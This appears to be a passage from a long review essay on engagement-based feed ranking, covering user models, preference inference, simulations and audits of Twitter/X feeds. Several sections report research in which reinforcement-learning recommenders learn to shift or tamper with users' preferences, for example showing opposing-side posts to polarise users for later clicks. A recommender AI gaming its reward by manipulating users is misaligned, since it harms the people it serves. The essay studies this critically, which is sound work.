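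Engagement is a safe guide if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no item's moreishness p exceeds a, and every item's value is within b of a typical value v₀, the user loses at most 2bN + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where N is the number of items she would view on her best feed. With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and N = 2, that is about 0.56 out of a utility of about 4. A recipe service might meet these conditions. A feed that mixes friends' news, election coverage and insults probably does not, particularly if *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) is right that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

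Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which situation it is in by asking users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If content is more likely to hook the impulsive self than to leave the reflective self wanting more (p greater than q), the average value of a session eventually falls as sessions get longer. The platform could also suggest a break mid-session and measure how many users leave right away.

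The model assumes, generously, that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth and can decide not to make it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a link in a friend's message can bring someone into the app without that decision, and they leave habit out of the model. Feed B becomes profitable again for a user who opens the app without thinking.

### Training one's own feed

A user who understands all this could try to teach the system what she wants by ignoring the posts that tempt her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to plan. In the model, her reflective self chooses whether to engage with a post, and her impulsive self determines for how long. Each time she ignores a tempting post, she gives up a little enjoyment now and gets better recommendations later.

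If people with other tastes dominate the system's expectations about her, refusing is worthwhile only when

planning horizon > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the worth of the posts she would rather see and r_a the worth of the tempting ones. If these are 1.0 and 0.8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the tempting posts are nearly as good, at 0.95, she must look more than 20 ahead. A user who plans less far than that gives in, and the system goes on showing her what holds her longest.

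A dislike button reduces the burden on a user, even if pressing it is a nuisance, because she no longer has to refuse every tempting post to show what she wants. Suppose tempting posts hold her attention twice as long as the others and the nuisance of pressing the button is 0.1. In the first case, the required horizon then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button helps only if people use it, and hardly anyone uses such controls.

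### Inferring value from what people do

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value much as psychologists treat depression or intelligence, as something that affects what people do but cannot be observed directly. The platform's engineers estimate the probability that a user values an item given everything the user did with it, P(V = 1 | behaviour), instead of choosing a weight for every action.

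To infer from users' actions whether they value a tweet, Milli and colleagues needed an "anchor", one action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet. They also drew a diagram of which actions depend on which others, then fitted the model to three days of data on how users responded to Twitter's automated notifications. From a starting probability of 0.5 that a user valued a tweet, a click raised the estimate to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77 and a reply to 0.93.

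Unlike a weighted sum, the model can also learn what combinations of actions mean. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened it from a notification on the phone's home screen (0.91), but much weaker evidence if the user was already in the app and clicked on the notification there (0.64).

The estimates depend heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, a click lowered the estimated probability that a user valued a tweet to 0.32. People often opened a tweet before deciding they disliked it, so clicks and complaints tended to occur together. When the researchers added a link between the two, the figure doubled. The anchor matters just as much, because when people never press "See less often", the model has little evidence that they don't value what they reply to. Milli and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense relative to each other.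 They recommend further checks, such as whether the estimates predict survey answers and whether complaints rise after a platform starts using them. They also argue that if a platform records only clicks, no method can infer from its data what users value.

Return visits are a promising source of evidence because, in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Suppose that for the user in the table above, with v = 3 and q = 0.5, the value of her alternatives, W, varies evenly between 0 and 3 from day to day. With p = 0 she visits every day and views 2 items. With p = 0.5 she visits on two days in three and views 3 items each time. With p = 0.8 she visits on one day in three and views 6. Her total viewing is the same in all three cases, and longer sessions alone would look like an improvement, so only the drop in visits shows that something is wrong.

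*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) used the time between visits as a measure of long-term engagement. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people visit more often when recommendations are good enough, but long use runs down their interest, so a well-timed break can lead to enough later use to make up for the interruption. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues went further in 2024 with what they called a System-2 recommender. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, it uses the timing of people's returns to judge whether recommendations match their reflective preferences. The weak point is the assumption that people return by considered choice, since someone may pick up the phone forty times a day because it buzzes.

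### When the feed changes what people want

The models so far assume that a user's preferences stay fixed while the system tries to discover them. Suppose instead that a woman likes local news in January, and that her feed causes her to like celebrity feuds instead by December. A feed full of feuds then satisfies her December preferences but not her January ones, so we can't judge whether it gives her what she wants until someone decides which preferences count.

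This matters most for systems that plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, so it can learn to accept less reward now for more later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them or because people who hold them react more strongly. A system that maximises long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move users towards the preferences that are easier to satisfy.

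The experiment used simulated users, who were more predictable, and so easier to serve, if they held certain preferences. Each system was judged against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if a random feed had replaced the recommender.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
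|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved the most engagement by changing users' preferences until its recommendations were worthless by their original standards. The penalised system gave equal weight to all three standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would consider that a small loss. They argue that the penalty for changing people's preferences "should not be zero, as current systems assume".

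The researchers do not claim to know the right trade-off. Their method treats a shift in users' preferences as safe if it resembles what would have happened anyway, which they approximate roughly with a random feed. The method would also penalise harmless influence, such as introducing someone to jazz. They designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it shows that this incentive can lead a recommender to manipulate users, but it does not show that this has happened on any real platform.

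*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a test for when a system exploits this incentive. The test compares the system with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's preferences. If the two would make different recommendations, the original is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering, meaning that part of its strategy makes sense only because it changes the user.

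Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and right-wing ones with probability 0.1, and that seeing five right-wing posts would raise the first figure to 0.6 (these effects are invented). Showing her those five instead of left-wing posts loses an expected 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 clicks, but the recommender then gains 20 × 0.2 = 4 over the next 20 left-wing posts. The trained system learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it first inferred their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing posts despite the low click rate, and later got more clicks from the polarisation it had caused. It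 tampered with every type of user except centrists.

Researchers have proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans show that most of these do not work for recommenders, because they require the system's information to be independent of the user's real preferences, which would leave a recommender with nothing to learn from. One remedy, rewarding the system according to a fixed model of what the user originally liked, could work in principle. But if she later becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep treating her as someone who isn't.

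The result depends on the assumption that seeing opponents' posts hardens people's views, which only experiments can test. It also applies less directly to a score like X's, which adds up predicted reactions to one post and has no term for the viewer's later tastes. Short-sighted ranking still shifted preferences in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, but by less. Engineers who choose weights by their long-run results could also bring back some of the pressure to shift preferences.

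*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) proves that, in its model, users who know that a feed influences them can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of it, while still getting some benefit. As with training a feed, users have to make the effort themselves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises a similar worry about chatbots. It favours personalisation but warns that such systems could gradually shift users' wishes in commercially or politically useful directions.

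Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target, because people's urges, goals, commitments and values can conflict and all change through use of the system. They propose governing the system's influence on preferences instead, by asking whether people would endorse the way their preferences are changing and by setting limits on manipulation. Endorsement seems the right thing to ask about, but a thorough enough manipulation would also make people endorse its results. It is therefore hard to do without some outside baseline, even one as crude as a random feed.

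### Asking people instead

A platform could avoid much of this inference by asking users what they want. In a survey, users can say that a post held their attention but they wish it hadn't, which no record of their behaviour can show. Survey answers and behaviour do differ in practice. In their 2023 audit, Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. Newer tools such as *CTRL-Rec* (2025) let people steer a recommender with instructions in ordinary language.

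Defenders of engagement reply that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than survey answers are, because people give up time to read or watch something and almost none to tick a box. Someone may say in a survey that he wants long reports on pension reform, because he would like to be someone who reads them, and then scroll past every one.

Aspirational answers are a problem, but asking a user about a post he has just read probably produces fewer of them than asking what he likes in general. Even sincere behaviour does not always show how much a session was worth to him. In the two-selves model, with v = 3 and W = 1, a six-item session is worth 12 to the user if he wanted every item, but nothing if he wanted only the first two and the content hooked him for the rest. His behaviour is identical and sincere in both cases. Behaviour is not always sincere, either. Shirali cites evidence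 that people already choose what to engage with partly to influence what they see next.

A more practical objection is that few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers mainly to check whether engagement tracks satisfaction. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If the two rise together, it can keep using its behavioural data. This check needs far fewer answers than training a model on them.

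A more fundamental objection is that ranking by users' reflective preferences is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues treat these as a person's actual preferences, which is a philosophical choice rather than a finding. Reflective preferences can be too strict. Someone who spends a tired evening watching silly videos may be quite right to enjoy them, and a platform that hides them because he once ticked a box is overruling him. A platform that ranks by engagement also favors one set of preferences, the impulsive ones, without asking users. Letting people set and change the ranking rule themselves is less paternalistic than either approach, provided that the controls work. Stray and colleagues warn that placebo controls can make users more satisfied without giving them any control.

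The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate but not when they hear the equivalent death rate. "Do you want to see more posts like this?" and "Was this worth your time?" may similarly bring out different preferences in the same person, so whoever writes the question has some power over the result. This is a reason not to treat any single survey question as the true objective, but a much weaker reason not to use several as a check on engagement, since engagement reflects only some of a user's preferences and engagement data alone cannot show where it gets them wrong.

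Even if a platform knew exactly what each user wanted from their own feed, ranking by those preferences would give no weight to the feed's effects on everyone else. In an exploratory part of the 2023 audit, ranking by stated preference reduced hostile content but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with, and users might be perfectly happy with that.

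## How ranking by engagement changes what is posted and what spreads

A model of a single user leaves out that user's effect on other readers and on authors. Each click or share can change the ranking that other people see, and authors may write more posts like those of theirs that do well. A feed could therefore become more extreme even if none of its readers did.

### How popularity feeds on itself

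D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled the first of these effects, estimated the model's numbers from people's behaviour, and then tested it on new participants. Users and news articles each have a position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), which never changes. Users arrive one at a time, see ten articles about the same event in order of popularity, and click on one. The chance that a user picks a given article is proportional to

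β^(10 − rank) × C

Here β measures how much a higher place on the list attracts clicks, and C is the probability that someone with the user's politics would pick an article of that leaning if ranking had no effect. After clicking, the user may also "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it.

A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus. The platform keeps separate rankings for left, centre and right users. Personalisation, set between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a user's points that the platform withholds from the other two groups' rankings. If the bonus is 100, a right-wing user who clicks on an article and highlights it by sharing it adds 101 points to it in all three rankings when personalisation is 0, but only in the right-wing ranking when personalisation is 1.

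In an experiment to estimate people's behaviour, 432 Americans saw lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made it 9% more likely to be clicked (β = 1.09), so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People at the extremes picked articles that matched their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists did so about twice as often. People at the extremes highlighted about half of what they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

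The model needs all three habits. If β were 1, people would ignore the order of the list and no ranking rule could change what they clicked. If left and right clicked on and highlighted the same articles, their separate rankings would not systematically diverge. The bonus favours the extremes because extreme users highlight more. With a bonus of 100, a click from someone who highlights half the time is worth 51 points on average, and a click from someone who highlights 35% of the time is worth 36, so the first person has 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking. With a bonus of only 10, the ratio would still be 1.3, so the effect does not depend on an unusually large bonus.

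The effect on moderates also depends on how the platform groups people. In this model, moderate and extreme left-wing users share a ranking, so articles that the extreme users highlight move up for moderates too. A ranking personalised for moderates alone would prevent this.

In simulations, personalisation and the bonus each increased both extremism (how far clicked articles were from the centre on average) and polarisation (the gap between the average positions of articles clicked by right-wing and left-wing users). Personalisation alone increased polarisation more than the bonus alone did on all four topics studied.

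The researchers then let 1,534 people's clicks update the rankings. Some participants saw a shared list ranked by clicks alone, and others saw fully personalised lists with a bonus of 100. The articles' average places on the lists (1 is the top) were:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
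| Personalised, left users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the personalised lists, left-wing and right-wing users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Extremism rose on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change. Polarisation rose on every topic except gender policy.

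The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work on real people, but it changed personalisation and the bonus together, so only the simulations separate their effects. There were only three lists per topic and setting, and clicks within a list influence one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of participants. Participants had to click on a political article, whereas real users can scroll past. The label "extreme" is broad, covering outlets that the news site Ground News classes as left or right as well as far left or far right. The study measured clicks and did not test whether people's views changed.

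The feedback loop may be stronger in real feeds because they also show how popular a post is. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues showed 204 people articles with random like and share counts. The articles with the fewest likes got 7.2% of clicks and those with the most got 21%. The counts predicted clicks better than either an article's place on the list or its politics.

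### Why creators combine quality with clickbait

In those experiments the articles were fixed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, ask what creators would make if they knew that the platform ranked by engagement. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of trickery, g, such as a sensational headline or an insult. In the paper's simplest example,

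engagement = q + g

value to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of a post made with no effort, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging post whose value to that user is not negative, and its creator earns 1.

Suppose t and α are both 1. A creator can add one unit of clickbait tricks before the post becomes worthless to the user. Each further unit needs a unit of quality to keep the user from leaving, so the posts with the most tricks are also the best made. If tricks take no effort (γ = 0), a creator willing to put in effort worth the whole prize of 1 makes a post with quality q = 1 and tricks g = 2. If γ is 0.5, the same effort produces only q = 0.33 and g = 1.33. Making tricks harder to produce cuts quality by two-thirds, because the creator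 has to divide the same effort between tricks and quality.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all users are alike, the average quality of what people consume falls as tricks take more effort. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in the example, the user gains nothing from this, because the creator adds tricks until they cancel out the benefit of the quality, leaving both posts with a value of zero. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would make no effort and the user would get a post worth 1.

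Engagement ranking is therefore worse than random selection for these users, but it can be better when users differ in how much they tolerate tricks. Differences between users can also hurt the platform, because when there are many distinct types of user, each creator competes for a small part of the audience and has little reason to invest. In one such case, the paper proves that ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

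The model assumes that users can tell what a post is worth before they consume it, which is a strange assumption about clickbait. The supporting data are also thin. Among political tweets from the 2023 Twitter audit, angrier ones had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.09 in ranked feeds and 0.14 in chronological ones. The paper treats likes as a sign of quality, but people may simply like angry tweets.

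### When users and creators both adapt

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations change both users' tastes and creators' styles. It represents each user's tastes and each creator's style as an arrow of length 1 in a space with any number of dimensions. A user likes a creator if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees. After each recommendation, the user's arrow turns towards the recommended creator if the user likes them, and away if not. Creators' arrows turn towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

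For example, with an update rate of 0.1, a user who sees a creator 60 degrees away turns about 2.4 degrees towards them, while a user who sees one 120 degrees away turns about 2.4 degrees further away. Repeated often enough, these turns push each user and creator towards full agreement or exact opposition.

The paper proves that this happens to the whole platform if every creator always has at least a fixed, positive chance of reaching every user, and if users and creators change slowly enough. The users' update rate must be below 1/2, and the creators' rate must be at most half the product of the users' rate and the smallest effect that a liked or disliked item can have. From almost any starting point, everyone then ends up as close as one likes to a single arrow or its exact opposite. This is because some finite series of recommendations leads to this state, and the platform never leaves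 it. Since that series always has a positive probability, it will occur sooner or later.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so "sooner or later" could mean a very long time. For the paper's main simulation, which has 50 creators and 100 users, the proof's lower bound on the probability of any particular set of recommendations in a single round is about 10 to the power of −257. But the simulations reached near-complete polarisation within 1,000 rounds.

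The theorem's definition of polarisation also includes universal agreement. The theorem therefore guarantees a loss of variety, but not necessarily a split into two hostile camps.

Some common remedies, such as adding random recommendations or a bonus for variety, fail in this model because every creator still has some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem applies. Limiting each user to the few creators who suit them best can work, because separate clusters of users and creators can then persist. In the simulation, the average similarity between creators (where 1 means they all lie along one line) fell from 1.00 when all 50 creators were eligible to be recommended to each user to 0.50 with ten and 0.27 with one.

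This result is compatible with the finding by D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues that personalisation increases polarisation, because the two papers measure different things. Theirs measures how far apart the left's and the right's reading is, while Lin and colleagues measure whether the platform as a whole still has many kinds of content. Narrow targeting can preserve many niches while keeping each person inside one. In the same simulation, the variety within each user's own recommendations fell from 0.42 to almost zero. A platform that wants "more diversity" therefore has to decide whether it means variety across the platform or within each user's recommendations.

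Like the user-tampering model, this one assumes that people move away from what they dislike. It also assumes that tastes can drift without limit. Polarisation was weaker when the researchers held some of each user's traits fixed, which may partly explain why real platforms look less uniform than the theorem predicts.

### Evidence that rewards change what people post

The creator models depend on people adjusting what they post to the response they get. William Brady and colleagues tested this for moral outrage in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021). They studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with a total of 240 participants. When people received more likes and shares for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it again. Users also adapted to the norms of their network. In ideologically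 extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares had less effect on whether users expressed it.

The likes in that study came from other people, so the study does not directly measure the effect of a ranking algorithm. Ranking acts earlier, by determining how many people see an outraged post and can reward it.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* supports the general idea that rewards shape how people post. Across four large datasets, the timing of people's posts fitted models of reward learning that researchers first developed to explain animal behaviour. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting again. These findings are stronger evidence about how often people post than about whether they become angrier.

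People may also pick up hostility from what they read. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group. The study had 742 participants, according to a co-author's summary in ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). A 2023 draft of the paper reports that the software classed 6.6% of the content displayed to users as toxic.

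Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that hiding this material over six weeks reduced the time people spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements they saw. Hiding it also made people's own posts less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts make people curious, which may explain the lost engagement.

This result gives a platform that judges changes by engagement a reason not to remove toxic posts. Facebook lost no activity when it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, but that changed only one ranking signal, while the extension removed every post its classifier flagged.

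The effect on users' own posts matters to the wider argument because what users read changed what they wrote. If one person's milder posts lead their readers to post more mildly too, hiding toxicity for everybody could have a larger effect than the experiment found. The experiment could not measure this because the participants were a tiny part of each platform and everyone around them went on posting as before.

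### Simulations with artificial users

Outside researchers can't rebuild a social network to see what happens, so some simulate one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, created 500 artificial users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini with a profile based on an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news items, reposted each other's posts and chose whom to follow. Each user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts.

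About 92% of the agents' follows stayed within their own party, for an average score of −0.84 on an index that runs from −1 (all follows within the party) to 1 (all follows across party lines). A tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was almost zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their basic set-up does not fully support this, because it chose the five posts from elsewhere by how often agents had reposted them, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. A version that put those posts in chronological order provides better evidence. The most-followed user then had 56 followers on average instead of 203, but the party divide remained and the link between partisanship and influence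 grew stronger. Engagement ranking therefore produced much of the inequality in this simulation, but the party divide formed without it.

In Larooij and Törnberg's explanation, reposts introduce people to new accounts, people follow some of them, and those follows determine which reposts they see next. If people repost out of partisan feeling, the network grows along partisan lines however posts are ranked.

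The simulation also tested other remedies, in stronger forms than a company would probably adopt. Showing more posts from political opponents had little effect. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, a form of bridging, raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan users. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

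It is hard to know how far to trust these results. Larooij and Törnberg, who have also published a critical review of such simulations, acknowledge that language models are opaque and socially biased, and that these simulations are even harder to match to real data than older kinds. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they may share the same biases. A model trained on a lot of text about American partisans may portray a Republican or a Democrat as a caricature who follows only their own side. The segregation would then come from the artificial users, which would explain why changing the feed failed to remove it. The agents could also post only about the news, while many real users rarely mention politics.

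A more recent simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by a researcher at Meta, did better on a narrower question. It exposed 13,835 agents to real posts from X and tested ways to increase engagement with verified news. Moving news to prominent places in the feed worked best. The researchers compared the results of another method, adding more news, with a study of human users and found effects in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. That is encouraging for short-term predictions about what people will click on, but it doesn't show that artificial users form friendships and factions as people do, which the result on segregation depends on.

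### The supply argument

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has concentrated too much on readers. Experiments usually test whether a ranked feed changes its readers' beliefs, and results have varied. But ranking also rewards some messages over others, and authors learn what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to read. Clementson calls this a "selection environment". On this view, ranking could seriously damage public information in the long term even if its effects on readers over a few months are small.

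The usual experiment changes the feed for only a few users, so it would miss changes in what authors post. Suppose a platform gives 1% of its users a chronological feed, and hostile posts get 40% fewer views among them. A hostile author loses about 0.4% of their total views and has no reason to write differently. As with a platform's own A/B tests, comparing the two groups misses whatever affects both. If the platform changed the feed for everyone, the same author would lose 40% of their views and might well change their style or give up.

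In a response to experiments on Meta's platforms, published in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger makes the stronger claim that the audience's feedback to producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. He bases this on his own model of supply and demand, and nobody has yet measured the effect on a large enough scale to settle the question. The Polish party that complained about Facebook's 2018 ranking change described such an effect, but this is only the party's own account.

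To test the supply argument, researchers would need a record of what the same accounts posted before and after a platform changed its ranking on a known date, and how many people saw each post. They could then compare authors who had depended heavily on the signal that changed, such as replies from strangers, with authors who had not. If the argument is right, the first group should change its style more, and gradually over the following months. Researchers would also have to track who joins and who leaves, because posts can become angrier on average without any author becoming angrier if calm authors lose their audience and stop posting.

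A platform could run a stronger test by randomly choosing authors, changing how it ranks their posts for all their readers, and tracking what they write for a year. This might still understate the effect, because authors copy one another and those in the comparison group would pick up some of the new style. Randomising whole countries or language communities would reduce copying between groups but leave far fewer units to compare.

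## Audits comparing feeds with what users say they value

An audit compares a recommender system's output with a baseline, without controlling the system. Two research teams have audited X's main feed and asked users what they wanted or valued. One team collected posts in February 2023 and the other in September and October 2024, so both audits predate X's January 2026 rewrite of its ranking system. The audits test fairly directly whether ranking by engagement gave people what they said they wanted.

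### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

For the earlier audit, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online studies. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the person's chronological feed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about the left and the right. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

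The researchers averaged each participant's ratings within each feed and compared the two averages. They report the differences in standard deviations (SD) of participants' averages in the chronological feed. Participants judged 8.5% of the tweets in their chronological feeds and 11.6% of those in their ranked feeds to be hostile to the tweet author's political opponents, a rise of 0.24 SD.

Partisanship, meaning a tweet's distance from the political centre, also rose by 0.24 SD. Expressed anger rose the most, by 0.47 SD. 26% of tweets in the ranked feeds expressed at least slight anger, compared with 18% in the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52%. The two kinds of feed contained about the same number of political tweets, so the ranking mainly changed which political tweets people saw.

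After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). They also felt angrier (0.27 SD) and happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, because they assumed that platforms choose rankings that bring people back. They preregistered their hypotheses and tested 26 outcomes, and every significant result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

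Milli and colleagues report that Twitter users' stated preferences depended on the subject. Across all tweets, people rated the ranked feed slightly higher than the chronological one (0.06 SD). They wanted 65% of the tweets in the ranked feed and 63% in the chronological feed, and rejected 13% in each. For political tweets, they rated the ranked feed lower (−0.18 SD), rejecting 22% of its political tweets and 16% of those in the chronological feed. A platform that surveyed its users about the feed as a whole would have found them mildly satisfied and missed the problem with politics. Twitter's own A/B tests would have missed it too, because they had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

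The ranked feed still showed users political tweets from the other side. Among left-leaning users, 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed leaned right, twice the share in the chronological feed. Among right-leaning users, about 21% leaned left in both feeds. By a simple measure of ideological segregation, the engagement-ranked feed was therefore better for left-leaning users, even though it made them feel worse about the right.

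### A feed built from users' own answers

Milli and colleagues then asked what the feed would have looked like if Twitter had ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty each person had rated, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents.

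The table compares three feeds with the chronological one. All figures are in standard deviations. A negative number means less of the outcome than in the chronological feed or, for feelings towards a group, worse feelings.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranked feed | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
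| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feeling towards opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Feeling towards own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Wish to see such tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The large gains in the last row follow from the method, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to measure the gains. The other rows of the stated-preference column are more informative. Ranking by what people said they wanted removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added.

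But it did so selectively. Compared with the ranked feed, it showed fewer political tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the opponents. So readers' stated preferences partly depended on which side was being attacked. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

This is the clearest measurement so far of a trade-off between values in a real feed. Satisfying users' stated preferences improved the general tone but probably reduced their contact with political opponents. To keep that contact, a platform would have to override some users' wishes or find opponents they were willing to read.

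The last column suggests that the choice may be less stark. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced animosity to well below its level in the chronological feed, and Milli and colleagues found that it did so without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. It also didn't lower the feed's stated-preference score. This was possible because users said they wanted to see nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so many users had more wanted tweets than the feed had places. A three-point scale doesn't separate tweets someone would love to see from those they would merely accept. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, and removing hostility might then measurably lower the stated-preference score.

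The pool of tweets was also small, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it. People might be glad to read civil posts from opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. A real platform has far more candidates, but it has to predict most users' answers, while Milli and colleagues had the actual answers for every tweet. They did not plan this part of the study in advance, and they present it as exploratory.

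Stated preferences may also favour the in-group more in politics than elsewhere. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people of the user's own race or religion. They suggest that people favour their own political side partly by considered choice, and that better measurement of preferences would therefore not fully remove this favouritism.

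The commercial case for following stated preferences depends on whether people come back. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on people's ideal preferences with ones based on their actual preferences. People were less likely to choose what the system recommended when it followed their ideal preferences, so a test that counted only clicks would have favored the other system. They also enjoyed the recommendations less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

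### Users' values and X's feed in 2024

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined what people care about in life, a broader question than whether they want to see a tweet. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 basic values, which fall into four groups. "Conservation" covers tradition, security and following rules, and is distinct from political conservatism. "Self-transcendence" covers caring for others, being dependable, and concern for all people and for nature. The other two groups are "openness to change" and "self-enhancement", which includes power and achievement.

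The researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

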